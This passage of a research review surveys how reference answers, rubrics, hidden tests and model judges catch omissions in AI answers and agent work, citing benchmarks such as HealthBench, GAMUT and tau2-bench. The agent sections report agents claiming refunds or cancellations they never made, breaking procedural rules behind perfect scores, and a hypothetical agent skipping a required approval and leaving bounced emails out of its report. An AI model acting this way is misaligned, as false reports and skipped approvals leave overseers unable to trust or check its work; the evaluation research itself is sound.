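Optional points can make up for a missing required point even when they have a lower weight. If they count half as much as required ones, the eight points in the reference are worth 6 + 2 × 0.5 = 7. The first summary gets 6/7. The second leaves out the penalty, but it has the other five required points and both optional ones (the parking and subletting rules), so it also gets 6/7. A developer who wants to reward optional content can score it separately and use that score only to break ties between answers that contain everything required.

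Some points are required only in the sense that an answer must include one of several alternatives. The expert's answer about ear wax named four kinds of drops to try before peroxide. A list that counted each as a separate point would give an answer recommending only glycerin one point out of four, even though one kind is enough. It is better to put the alternatives in a group:

required coverage = groups with at least one acceptable item in the answer / all groups

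A required point with no alternatives forms its own group. For the ear wax question, one group would hold the different drops, and another would hold a direct reply about whether the habit is harmful. The expert's answer never gave that reply, so any list taken mechanically from the reference would omit it. The person who marks the points should therefore start from the question and not just sort what the reference contains.

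Marking a point as optional also has a drawback, because the judge will no longer flag its absence. A lawyer might mark the penalty as optional because most tenants stay for the full term. The coverage check would then pass every summary that omits it, as if the reference had never mentioned it. When the lawyer is unsure about a point, the better choice depends on whether a missed omission or a false alarm would do more harm.

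The judge's prompt has to make the same distinction. One prompt in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) requires all the essential information from the reference and permits extra details. That suits open-ended questions better than Shi and colleagues' instruction to discourage content beyond the reference. But the judge still has to decide which points are essential, and models agree poorly on importance when they have no rubric. Marking the essential points beforehand holds every answer to the same requirements.

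Another method is to score the answer and the reference separately instead of comparing them. In *QUEST* (2026), a paper on training research agents, the judge scores the answer and a reference report on the same rubric. The reference shows what a given score should mean, but an answer with a different structure or style can still score higher. When the researchers removed the reference in an early test, about half of the answers scored close to the maximum. Separate scoring reduces the pressure to resemble the reference, but the rubric alone then determines which omissions count.

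### Using several references

A second reference can show the judge which features of the first were incidental. If one expert writes a paragraph about ear wax and another writes two sentences, length is not a requirement.

Adding more reference answers doesn't always help. In Yim and colleagues' study, with three expert answers instead of one, the correlation between judges' scores and doctors' ratings rose on the wound questions, from 0.32 to 0.38 for GPT-4o and from 0.25 to 0.37 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. On the dermatology questions it fell slightly, from 0.42 to 0.38 for GPT-4o and from 0.44 to 0.41 for Gemini. The researchers suggest that the dermatology references varied too much, since some questions had several different answers.

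Three references also did not make the scores a good guide to completeness. GPT-4o's scores correlated with the doctors' overall ratings at 0.38 on both sets of questions, but with their completeness ratings at only 0.23 for dermatology and 0.29 for wounds. GPT-4o gave one overall score, so it might have tracked completeness better if the prompt had asked for a separate completeness rating.

Whether the judge sees the references separately or together also matters. When Shi and colleagues had judges decide once with each reference and then took a majority vote, accuracy rose to 78.9%, from 78.2% with a single reference. With a similarity prompt, a single reference gave 77.0%. Putting three references in one prompt lowered that to 76.2% when the judge considered the answer's overall similarity to all three, and to 74.8% when it looked for the closest match. Using the references separately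 seems safer, though it takes several times as many judgments for a small gain.

One option is to accept an answer if it closely matches any reference. *LLM-Based Multi-Reference Evaluation for Efficient and Robust Assessment of Phrase Break Annotations* (2026) uses this rule to check where a speaker should pause in a sentence, and has a model generate the alternative references. The rule suits that task because each reference is a complete and valid way to say the sentence.

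For a lease summary, the same rule would let an answer pass by matching the least complete reference. If one of three lawyers forgot the rent rise, a summary that also left it out could match that lawyer's reference and pass. A safer method is to let answers follow any of the references in style and optional points, but to make every answer cover a single list of required points drawn from all three.

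## What can replace a reference answer for open-ended questions?

When there is no reference answer, the best substitute is probably a rubric for that specific question, written or checked by someone who knows the subject. Models can produce references, answer keys and rubrics much more cheaply, but they tend to leave out items they would recognize if asked. Like reference answers, all of these substitutes can miss errors, because no list of required points can anticipate every false claim. When researchers added one serious error to answers from three medical benchmarks, the rubric score stayed the same in 58% to 89% of cases.

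### The judge writes its own reference

The easiest substitute for a reference answer is one the judge writes itself before grading. GPT-4 did this in the early test on ten math questions. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested the method with 11 judges on 21 sets of questions, including exams, math and writing tasks. Three other models, mostly weaker, wrote the answers being graded.

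Without a reference, a judge's ability to answer a question was a weak predictor of whether it would grade another model's answer correctly. The researchers measured this with a partial correlation that controlled for whether the answer under review was right. Of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, 25 had a correlation below 0.3. When the judges used references they had written themselves, 22 of the 33 were above 0.5.

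Self-written references make a judge's grades depend more on its own knowledge, so the grades can improve where the judge is right and get worse where it is wrong. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, these references helped only the judges that could answer more than half of the questions. Lin and colleagues expect that threshold to vary between datasets.

They also warn that a judge whose own answer is wrong may penalize a correct answer that doesn't match it. They infer this from the MMLU-Pro pattern and did not measure it separately, but it fits what Krumdick and colleagues found with wrong references.

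Lin and colleagues tested correctness, so the effect on omissions is an inference. Writing the reference before reading the answer keeps the answer from narrowing what the judge considers, as a short description of a car narrowed what the students considered. But the reference still depends on the judge's own knowledge and attention.

Suppose a model leaves the rent rise out of 40% of its lease summaries and also writes the reference in a separate run. If the two runs were independent, the reference would include the rent rise, and so expose the omission, in 60% of the cases where the summary leaves it out. The real figure would probably be lower, because the same model is likely to overlook the same clause twice.

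### A model writes the answer key

A single answer from the judge may be too narrow, so a developer might instead ask a model to list everything that belongs in an answer key. Chen and colleagues, who formally argued why a reviewer needs a list, also tested how well models write one.

In the simplest test, a model received 15 English words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". It either listed all the words that fit the rule or answered a separate question about each word. Both tasks used the same words and needed almost no outside knowledge. The table shows F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

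| Model | Listing all the words | Judging each word |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning off | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning off | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning on | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning on | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Chen and colleagues limit their main conclusion to keys that a model writes in one pass without reasoning, which they describe as the usual practice. A small amount of reasoning nearly closed the gap, presumably because it let the model check the words one by one before answering. Asking for the rule as a short program also worked, and all three Qwen models they tried reached an F1 of at least 0.978.

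Putting a checkbox beside every word helped less than having the model judge each word separately. The checkboxes raised Qwen2.5 14B's score from 0.40 to 0.53, but it reached 0.76 with separate judgments.

Most open-ended questions have no rule that a model can apply so mechanically. The closest experiment is with software, where automated tests serve as the answer key for a program. Models wrote tests from a description of what the program should do, and the researchers ran those tests on programs known to be right or wrong. Qwen2.5 72B's tests rejected 97% of the wrong programs but accepted only 42% of the correct ones. Many of the tests specified the wrong output or checked for something that wasn't in the description.

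With reasoning, the share of correct programs that passed Claude Opus 4.8's tests rose from 49% to 79%. For GPT-5.1's tests, the share fell from 39% to 32%, a drop that could be due to chance.

These keys list acceptable answers, so a missing entry makes the grader reject a good answer. The grader would instead pass a bad answer if the lawyer's list were missing an entry, because that list describes what is required. The experiments are still relevant to omission neglect because both kinds of list are only useful if they are complete, and models had trouble completing them.

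They also suggest that a developer can get a better list of the required points in a lease by asking the model about each clause separately instead of asking for all the important clauses at once. The model then makes many separate judgments rather than one list, which takes more model calls. This method resembles how models extracted lists of facts from medical consultations, and it can't be used for a question with no source text.

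### Checking a model-written key

Chen and colleagues filtered out bad keys by discarding any set of tests that rejected a program known to be correct. For the four Qwen2.5 models, the filter cut the share of correct programs rejected from 58–81% to 1–5%, but it also discarded 61–80% of the test sets.

A developer could do the same with a lease summary that a lawyer has approved. If that summary lacks items on the model-written list, the list probably includes too much. This check won't find a list that includes too little, because the approved summary would also pass if the list left out the rent rise.

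Having a model review the answer key is less reliable. The researchers took sets of synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and either added two wrong words or removed two right ones. They then asked models to correct the altered sets.

| Reviewer | Added words caught | Missing words restored |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86% | 38% |
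| GPT-5.1 | 86% | 57% |

The two smaller models caught additions six to seven times as often as omissions. The larger models seemed to narrow the gap, but mostly because they suggested more words whether or not any were missing. Qwen2.5 72B proposed an average of 5.5 unneeded words per complete key, compared with about one for the smaller models. GPT-5.1 added words to 84% of the complete keys.

WordNet also lacks some synonyms, so a few of those suggestions may have been reasonable. To rule this out, the researchers repeated the test with the lists of 15 words, where the model could see every candidate. GPT-5.1 restored 64% of the missing words but also added words to 54% of the complete keys, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was clear for removals: it removed 94% of the planted wrong words and made removals from 64% of the clean keys. DeLucia and colleagues' medical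 judges behaved similarly when a prompt told them to search for missing information.

Asking the same model several times didn't solve the problem either. The researchers pooled ten lists from each model and had that model filter the pooled list. The pooled lists contained at most 55% of the right answers, and the filtered lists were no better overall than a single attempt.

### What a flawed key costs in training

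Chen and colleagues also measured the harm from using such a key as a training reward. They trained copies of Qwen2.5 3B to give a single word or number, rewarding each answer that appeared in a key. One copy learned from a key that Qwen2.5 14B had written in one pass, and another from the full set of accepted answers. The tasks were to name a synonym and to name a number that fits a rule, such as being between 20 and 80 and divisible by 3 or 5.

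| Task | Accepted answers in the model's key | Accuracy, model's key | Accuracy, full set | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 51% | 72.6% | 91.1% | 18.5 |
| Numbers | 93% | 95.3% | 97.2% | 1.9 |

The full set gave the better result in all six pairs of runs on each task. The 1.9-point difference is the cleaner estimate because the right numbers can be checked by arithmetic. The 18.5-point difference is in agreement with WordNet, and the copy that did better had trained on the same WordNet sets used to test it.

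Omissions also explain only part of the synonym result. Before training, about 26% of the answers that the model's key rewarded were wrong by WordNet's standard, while only about 12% of the trained model's correct answers went unrewarded. Chen and colleagues attribute most of the damage to the wrong entries. Training with the flawed keys still made both models more accurate.

The harm therefore depends on how bad the answer key is, and no single figure applies to other tasks. One-word answers also can't show whether training on an incomplete list teaches a model to omit needed points from a longer answer.

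### Experts write a rubric for each question

Instead of writing a full answer, an expert can list what a good answer should do. HealthBench is the best-known example. As Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, describe it, 262 physicians from 60 countries produced about 5,000 conversations about health, each with its own criteria. Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things the answer should not do. A judge rules on each criterion separately, and then

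score = points earned, positive and negative / total positive points available

A rubric like this resembles a reference answer split into weighted points, but it can also include requirements that a reference answer would only imply, such as asking about symptoms before giving advice.

A rubric's weights matter a great deal. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) discusses a study by Ismail and colleagues with 184 criteria across five difficult clinical scenarios. Leading models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those essential for safety. Without weights, high scores on the easy criteria would have hidden much of that shortfall.

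The list comes from what the physicians thought of, so it can have gaps like those in the clinicians' reference notes. The list is also expensive to write, so many developers have models draft the criteria and people check them.

### GAMUT: rubrics for questions with many good answers

*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* introduces GAMUT, a benchmark that works this way. It has 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. In one question, the wearer is looking at jollof rice, a West African dish, and asks what it is, what goes into it and how to make it.

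Each rubric has two levels. The upper level describes the structure of a good answer using five types of item:

- a single fact, such as the name of the dish
- a strict list, in which the answer needs every item
- a flexible list, in which it needs only some of them
- a process, whose steps must be in order
- a relationship between things, such as how two options compare.

Each item is also classed as critical, valuable or background. Fixed rules then turn the upper level into a checklist, which forms the lower level, so the judge makes only one narrow check at a time.

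Flexible lists are the most useful part for open-ended questions, and 86% of the rubrics include one. Suppose a question asks what people cook with an ingredient, and seven dishes are acceptable answers. The rules produce one critical check, that the answer names at least two of the seven, and a less important check for each dish. Two answers that name different pairs of dishes both pass the critical check, and naming more earns extra credit. An ordinary checklist would either require all seven dishes or ignore them. The same method could handle the alternative ear drops in the *MORQA* example.

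Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the rubrics after searching the web. In a second pass, it looked for checks that covered only one item from what seemed to be a longer list, then searched again for the rest. This is a sensible precaution, because a single item can be a sign that related ones were left out. Trained annotators then revised the rubrics in two rounds.

GAMUT scores each level of importance separately. If *M*, *P*, *S* and *C* are the numbers of checks that the answer meets, partly meets, misses and contradicts, then

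score = (*M* + 0.5*P* − 2*C*) / (*M* + *P* + *S* + 2*C*)

The overall score weights critical checks at 0.6, valuable ones at 0.3 and background ones at 0.1. The table applies this formula to the lease, treating all six of the tenant's points as critical.

| Summary | Met | Missed | Contradicted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four plain points | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| The same, without the deposit | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 |
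| The same, with the wrong deposit | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.14 |
| The four plain points, plus a false claim that the tenant may sublet | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |

A summary loses far fewer points for leaving out the deposit than for getting it wrong, which seems right because a tenant might act on the summary. But it loses no points for the false claim about subletting, because no check covers subletting.

The benchmark's results show a similar trade-off between omissions and errors. The table gives percentage scores for four of the 14 models, along with the share of checks each one met, missed or contradicted. The models partly met the remaining checks.

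| Model | Score | Met | Missed | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7 | 55.2% | 29.2% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1 | 45.3% | 38.6% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5 | 49.2% | 32.6% | 5.2% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 5.1 | 14.2% | 68.3% | 8.3% |

Claude Opus 4.8 missed more checks than its predecessor but still scored higher, partly because it contradicted half as many checks. A developer who cares about omissions should therefore look at the share of missed checks as well as the score.

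*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* concludes that models fail mainly by omission rather than error. This is true of the points on the checklist, since every model missed far more of them than it contradicted. But an invented fact about something not on the checklist counts as neither a miss nor a contradiction, so these figures don't measure how often models fabricate.

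The ranking may also depend on who drafted the rubrics. Gemini models took three of the top four places, and a Gemini model chose most of the rubric points. The ranking stayed the same when Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge, so favoritism in the judging is unlikely. But both judges used the same rubrics, so comparing their rankings can't reveal a bias in the choice of points. The human revisions may have reduced any such bias, and Gemini may be better at these questions.

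### Rubrics built from search results

The next step is to remove the human reviewers. In *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation*, Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B write medical rubrics. The model searches trusted medical websites and splits what it finds into separate facts. It also identifies what the person asking needs, including any missing information that the answer should ask for. It then writes the criteria, compares them with the facts and adds whatever is missing.

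The generated rubrics covered 50.2% of the points in physicians' criteria for 254 HealthBench conversations, compared with about 41% for rubrics that GPT-4o wrote in one step without searching. On LLMEval-Med, a Chinese benchmark, they covered 31.9%, compared with about 29% for GPT-4o's rubrics.

The generated rubrics therefore missed half of what the physicians asked for. Some of those points may have been optional, since physicians' lists differ too. The researchers found that working out what the person needs improved coverage more consistently than the other steps. That makes sense, because a medical website can list the warning signs of an illness without showing which ones matter to this patient. Similarly, a search about leases would turn up advice to check for an early-departure penalty, but not an unusual rent rise in this particular lease.

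The generated rubrics did much better in another test. GPT-4.1 made one harmful change to each good answer, such as removing a warning or changing how urgently the patient should seek care. A judge with the generated rubric distinguished the good answers from the altered ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.977.

This result probably doesn't carry over to ordinary grading, where the judge sees one answer at a time. Here the judge saw the good answer and the altered one together, so it could find the missing warning in the good answer, which in effect served as a reference.

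### Errors that no criterion mentions

Farrow and colleagues ran the more realistic test, in which a judge scored each answer separately. They used answers by OpenAI's o3 to questions from three medical benchmarks. A second model planted one error in each answer without access to the rubric. The errors came from a list of 13 types, including wrong doses, invented studies and missing steps. A program checked that the rest of the answer had hardly changed, and another model checked that the error could affect the patient's care.

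To confirm that the errors mattered, 12 clinical reviewers examined 117 of the pairs, with two reviewers for each. In 80% of reviews, they said the error could change the diagnosis or the patient's care.

The table shows how the scores of the original and flawed answers compared.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Original higher | Same score | Flawed higher | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
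| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

Even the 31.1% on HealthBench overstates how often the rubrics detected the error. The flawed answer scored higher in 11.2% of pairs, most likely because the judge's rulings vary a little from one answer to the next. The same variation must have produced some of the pairs in which the flawed answer scored lower.

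HealthBench Professional did worst, perhaps because it has only about two criteria per question, compared with 11 for HealthBench. The original answers may also have contained errors, since nobody had checked them.

The type of error made a large difference. These are some of the results for HealthBench.

| Planted error | Original higher | Same score | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to wait when the patient needs care | 72.8% | 23.6% | 0.846 |
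| Treatment that contradicts the evidence | 60.5% | 34.0% | 0.774 |
| Critical step left out | 33.6% | 55.8% | 0.615 |
| Wrong dose | 19.9% | 68.5% | 0.541 |
| Wrong numerical threshold | 15.8% | 71.9% | 0.518 |
| Invented study or statistic | 18.8% | 65.6% | 0.516 |

Many rubrics cover the error of wrongly telling a patient to wait, because physicians can anticipate it. Physicians can't list every wrong dose or invented study that a model might produce, yet the reviewers all agreed that the wrong doses and thresholds they saw could change a patient's care.

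Grading with a rubric can miss omissions, even though rubrics seem best suited to catching them. Removing a critical step left the score unchanged in more than half of the pairs, although reviewers said in 17 of 18 reviews that such a removal could change the patient's care. The most likely explanation is that many of the removed steps were not in the rubric.

A better judge wouldn't fix most of this. The researchers graded a similar set of HealthBench pairs again with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2, and identical scores were still the most common result. More specific criteria help. If a lease rubric requires only that the summary mention a penalty, a summary that gives the penalty as one month's rent instead of two will pass. It would fail a criterion that includes the amount.

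### A separate check for false claims

Specific criteria still can't catch a false claim about a subject the rubric leaves out, such as subletting. To catch such a claim, the judge needs to check the answer against outside evidence.

Farrow and colleagues tested fact-checking by web search on 380 HealthBench pairs in which the rubric had given both answers the same score. They left out planted omissions because an omission contains no claim to look up. A model split each answer into claims, searched the web for each one, and decided whether the results supported it. The model selected the planted error as a claim to check in 88.7% of cases and flagged it as unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors that the rubric had missed.

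However, it flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, and nobody checked whether those flags were false alarms or real mistakes by o3. Until someone does, a flag is a better reason to send an answer to a human reviewer than to fail it automatically.

The researchers also tried adding a rubric criterion for each type of error, such as that the answer must not invent evidence. With these criteria, the judge caught 90.6% of the invented studies in a sample of HealthBench answers, but it often flagged real studies as invented, especially ones published after its training. The approach works only for types of error that someone has thought to include.

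When there is a source text, the judge doesn't need a web search and can check the claim about subletting against the lease.

Jiang and colleagues recommend scoring completeness and correctness separately, as Yu and colleagues did, and capping the score when an answer fails on a safety-critical point, so that other points can't make up for it. A lease summary would then pass only if it contained every required clause and made no false claim that could change what the tenant does. The loss of accuracy in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run suggests that these safeguards matter most when the score is used as the reward in training.

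## Can reference answers expose missing work in agentic tasks?

Reference answers can expose only some of the missing work in an *agentic task*, where a model takes many steps with tools and its work includes actions as well as a final text. A reference for the finished product exposes an omission only if it changes that product. An agent can skip an approval, fail to run a test or leave a failure out of its report and still produce something that looks right. Graders can catch some of these omissions by inspecting the system the agent worked on or the log of its actions. But most studies of agent grading measure whether graders judge success and failure correctly, and few measure how often they notice an omission.

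### What a correct result can hide

Suppose a landlord asks an agent to raise the rents of 40 tenants by 20% in a database and email each tenant. The landlord tells the agent to get approval for the new figures first and to try the change on a copy of the database. The agent sets all 40 rents correctly and reports that it has updated the rents and notified the tenants. The reference is a correct table of the new rents and a sample report with the same two claims.

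The agent's work matches the reference perfectly, yet four things could be missing:

| What is missing | In this example | Where a grader could find it |
|---|---|---|
| A required step | The landlord never approved the figures | The log of the agent's actions |
| A test | The agent never tried the change on a copy | The log |
| A side effect, left out of the report | The update erased the record of past rents | The whole database, before and after |
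| A failure, left out of the report | Two of the emails bounced | The mail log, compared with the report |

The sample report doesn't help with the bounced emails, because its author wrote it for a run in which every email arrived.

A reference sequence of steps would include the approval and the test, but scoring agents by how many of its steps they match can reward the wrong agent. Suppose the expert opened 40 records and edited 40 rents one at a time. With the approval and the test, that makes 82 steps, not counting the emails. One agent gets the approval, runs the test, and then reads and updates all the records with two commands, so it matches only 2 of the 82 steps, or 2%. Another agent copies the expert's 80 routine steps but skips the approval and the test, and it matches 98%. The agent that ignored the landlord's instructions therefore scores far higher. As with written references,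 someone has to mark which parts are required.

### Comparing the final state

A grader can avoid the problem of alternative routes by checking the result of the agent's work. τ-bench and its successor, τ²-bench, do this for customer service tasks, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer of a business such as an airline or a shop and changes records in a database. According to *Veritas* (2026), a paper on building graders for agents, τ²-bench's official grader can compare the final database with the one the reference solution produces. It can also check for expected tool calls and search the agent's messages for required text.

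The database comparison is good at catching a missing change, whatever the agent says. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 1,730 failed τ²-bench runs. In 616 of them (35.6%), the agent's last message claimed an action, such as a refund or a cancellation, that had not happened. In 753, the agent either admitted that it had not finished or handed the customer to a person. The other 361 were ambiguous, and the researchers sorted the messages by matching phrases, so these counts are approximate. A judge that read only the last message would have had little evidence that the 616 claims were false, although the study didn't test such a judge.

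The database comparison is much weaker when the right outcome is no change. *Veritas* found 24 airline tasks in which the reference solution never alters the database. An agent that does nothing passes the comparison on all of them, and these tasks don't score the expected calls either. If the correct response is to check a booking and explain why the airline can't cancel it, the database doesn't show whether the agent checked anything.

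*Veritas* also includes a test similar to the earlier one in which researchers deleted one fact from a clinical note. This test takes agents' runs and removes the last action that changed the database, which is a neat way to plant an omission in agentic work. However, it uses the official grader's verdicts as the correct labels, so it can show whether another grader agrees with the official one but not whether the official one misses omissions.

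A correct final state also doesn't show how the agent reached it. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) checked 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, that had perfect τ²-bench scores. In 48 of them (83%), the agent broke at least one procedural rule. In 11 instances, it did arithmetic in its reply instead of using the required calculator tool. These are real omissions that the outcome score missed, but they vary in importance. In the paper's example, the agent added $248 and $259 without the tool and got the correct total, $507. Skipping the landlord's approval would be much more serious.

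*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) applies a broader check to τ-bench runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3. It classifies a success as corrupt if the agent fails any of six conditions, which include following company policy, answering every direct question and claiming only actions it has performed. By this standard, 27% to 78% of the reported successes were corrupt. Excluding them lowered the share of tasks that an agent completed in all four attempts from 18–58% to 2–24%.

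The six conditions cover false statements and forbidden actions as well as missing actions, so that range isn't an omission rate. GPT-5 also acted as the judge, including for its own runs. Cao and colleagues count missing actions separately by comparing each run with the benchmark's list of correct actions. But when they reviewed 131 cases by hand, they found tasks whose definitions left out legitimate ways to proceed, so some of the "missing" actions may have been unnecessary.

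### Hidden tests and expected forms

Coding tasks usually use hidden tests instead of a reference answer. The agent reads a problem description and changes the code, and then a program runs tests that the agent has never seen. Each test checks one behavior and either passes or fails. In principle, this method accepts any code that behaves correctly.

The tests often check for details that the agent had no way to know. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,001 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection used to train coding agents, and found that the tests for 55% of them could reject valid work. In about half of those cases, the tests required behavior that the task description didn't specify. Tests that depended on an exact string, an unspecified interface or an arbitrary design choice each appeared in about a fifth. For instance, an agent might handle an error correctly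 but fail because its error message was worded differently.

The researchers repaired some of the tasks by stating the missing requirement. The same model then solved each one an average of 2.1 more times in eight attempts, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same. This is good evidence that many of the earlier failures came from the task description, so a failed test doesn't reliably show that an agent neglected something. Among tasks the model had never solved, 74% had flawed tests of this kind, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved, so a developer who studies only the hardest tasks will see a higher proportion of misleading failures.

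Hidden tests also pass wrong patches. Of 1,854 distinct patches that passed the tests in a set the researchers call Clean, 26.1% were wrong, and the researchers couldn't determine whether another 37.3% were correct. A patch that fixes only part of a problem could pass if no test covers the rest, much as a lease summary that omits a clause can pass when the reference omits it too. But the 26.1% includes wrong patches of every kind, so it's only indirect evidence about omissions.

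Broader audits have found similar problems with other automatic graders. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 496 runs from four benchmarks for agents that use tools, including the shopping tasks in τ²-bench. The official verdict differed from the experts' in 92 runs (18.5%). Some graders failed successful agents because the graders accepted only one route, searched for exact text or had an incorrect expected answer. Others passed agents that had done incomplete or incorrect work.

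Replacing the fixed checks with a model judge didn't solve this. LiveMCPBench uses a model judge, and 23 evaluations of the same setup gave scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. Vaghasiya and colleagues recommend first using programs to check facts, such as whether a file or calendar entry exists, and using a model only for what a program can't judge, such as the quality of an explanation. The model can't overrule a failed check. That seems sensible for omissions, because a fluent report then gets no credit if the work behind it is missing. They built their own benchmark this way and found that its verdicts matched those of experts 95.5% of the time, but nobody outside the team has confirmed that figure.

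State checks also did best in an audit of agents that operate a computer through its screen. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reviewed "fail" verdicts from five benchmarks and found that 15.3% were wrong, mostly because the grader had rejected successful work. On WebArena, which checks strings, web addresses and page contents, 5 of 23 verdicts wrongly rejected acceptable behavior. On WorkArena, which uses programs to inspect the final state, none of the 24 verdicts was wrong. These samples are small, and the audit covered only failures, so it doesn't show how often runs pass with work missing.

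Some errors come from the test environment rather than the tests. *Veritas* ran the reference solutions for 66 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, and 22 failed their own tests. The paper's own setup may have caused these failures, but a developer should run the same check before blaming an agent.

A strict pass rule catches omissions that an average score can hide. *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 82 tasks that a research intern might do, and an agent passes a task only if it passes every hidden test. Failed runs still passed 52% to 66% of the individual tests on average. In one task, the agent reviews a manuscript with fabricated results, which a careful reader can detect because they all end in the same digits. Most agents listed smaller flaws but missed the fabrication. The strict rule fails them for this omission, although an average would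 have given them substantial credit.

This is one of the few cases here in which a grader demonstrably caught an omission, and it worked because the task's author knew exactly what the review had to mention. However, the rule's reliability depends on the quality of the tests. Wang and colleagues relied heavily on text pattern matching to avoid using a model judge, and they concede that this made the evaluation less robust.

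### Human deliverables and detailed rubrics

Many professional tasks have no single correct end state and no obvious tests. One option is to compare the agent's work with a person's. In OpenAI's GDPval (2025), professionals chose the better of two unlabeled deliverables, one from a model and one from an experienced worker. In the Remote Labor Index (2025), evaluators compared agents' work on freelance projects with a human freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agents' work.

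A human deliverable, like a written reference, can reveal missing content. If the freelancer supplied a floor plan, a cost estimate and a set of drawings, the evaluator can easily see that the agent left out the estimate. But the human deliverable doesn't show whether the freelancer checked the measurements, so it can't reveal that the agent skipped that check. Both benchmarks also score the agent's deliverable as a whole, so a low score may reflect missing content or poor quality. Reading either benchmark as a measure of omission detection would be a guess.

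A task-specific rubric can cover an agent's work as well as its final product. PaperBench (2025), also from OpenAI, tests whether agents can reproduce the results of machine-learning papers. It divides the task into small requirements (8,316 by Wang and colleagues' count), and a model judge grades each one. Some requirements cover whether the agent wrote a piece of code, and others cover whether the code ran and whether its results match the paper's. An agent that writes an experiment but never runs it therefore loses credit, even if its final report reads well.

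A short rubric for the landlord's task could cover whether the agent got approval before saving the rents, tried the change on a copy and kept the old records. It wouldn't need to specify how the agent should read or edit the database. Like rubrics for written answers, it would have gaps, and side effects are especially hard to list in advance. Comparing the whole database before and after would catch an erased record even if nobody had predicted it.

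The judge also needs enough evidence to assess each item. In the audit of computer-use benchmarks, two model judges looked for successful runs that the official graders had rejected. One judge found 14 with screenshots and 8 without them, and the other found 10 with and 6 without. A written log may not show what was on the screen, so a judge that sees only the log can mistake a completed step for a missing one.

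### Does a score for the process add anything?

Two 2026 studies tested how scores for an agent's work relate to the result. In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology*, Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) gave agents raw measurements of gene activity in tissue and asked for scientific conclusions. Across 24 tasks, the most successful agents passed only 8 of their 72 runs.

A program graded the final answers against a fixed vocabulary. The researchers accept that this penalizes some valid conclusions they hadn't anticipated. When they reviewed runs by hand, they found agents that had reached part of the accepted answer but lost credit for using a different name or a term outside the vocabulary. Other agents lost credit because they had left something out, and the pass-or-fail score doesn't distinguish omissions from wording mismatches.

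The researchers therefore wrote a second set of rubrics for the process. Each one lists "chokepoints", decisions that any reasonable route to the answer should include, such as choosing the right comparison or doing a necessary sanity check. This is a good way to require important steps without dictating a whole sequence. The researchers kept the chokepoints out of the official score, partly because strict grading of intermediate steps might have forced them to reveal the intended route to the agents.

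Four model judges used the rubrics to score 792 runs, only 47 of which had a correct final answer. Those 47 runs averaged 72.2% and the rest averaged 45.8%, with an AUC of 0.79. But among the top tenth of runs by rubric score, only 34.2% had the correct answer.

The judges agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.93, but they all used the same rubric and could share its mistakes. Gemini 3.5 Flash tied for the most correct answers, yet its runs averaged 46.5% on the rubrics, compared with about 63% for GPT-5.5. Diks and colleagues suspect a weakness in either the rubrics or the accepted answers. Gemini may have taken valid routes that the rubrics didn't recognize, or it may sometimes have reached the right answer after skipping important checks.

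The AUC shows that the process score tracks success, but not that judges notice skipped steps. The researchers' hand review of 75 runs is more direct evidence of what was missing. In 12 of those runs, the main fault was that the agent missed important background data or a sanity check. The clearest cases were tasks in which the researchers had deliberately swapped the labels for adult and aged animals, and the agents consistently failed to notice. The researchers chose the 75 runs to cover unusual cases as well as ordinary ones, so 12 in 75 isn't an estimate of how often agents make such omissions.

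In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a judge's score for an agent's process predicts anything more once a developer knows whether the work passed the visible check and how much the run cost.

Their agents wrote software tests that should expose a known bug. The visible check ran each test on the faulty code, where it should fail. A hidden check tested whether it passed once the bug was fixed and still failed after an unrelated change. Of 1,255 runs, 722 produced a test that failed on the faulty code, but only 208 passed the hidden check. The visible check was not enough to identify good tests, so there was plenty of room for a process score to help.

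The researchers predicted the hidden result from the visible one and the cost, then added a judge's score and measured the change in AUC.

| Judge | AUC of the score alone | Gain over visible result and cost | Gain after adding simple counts |
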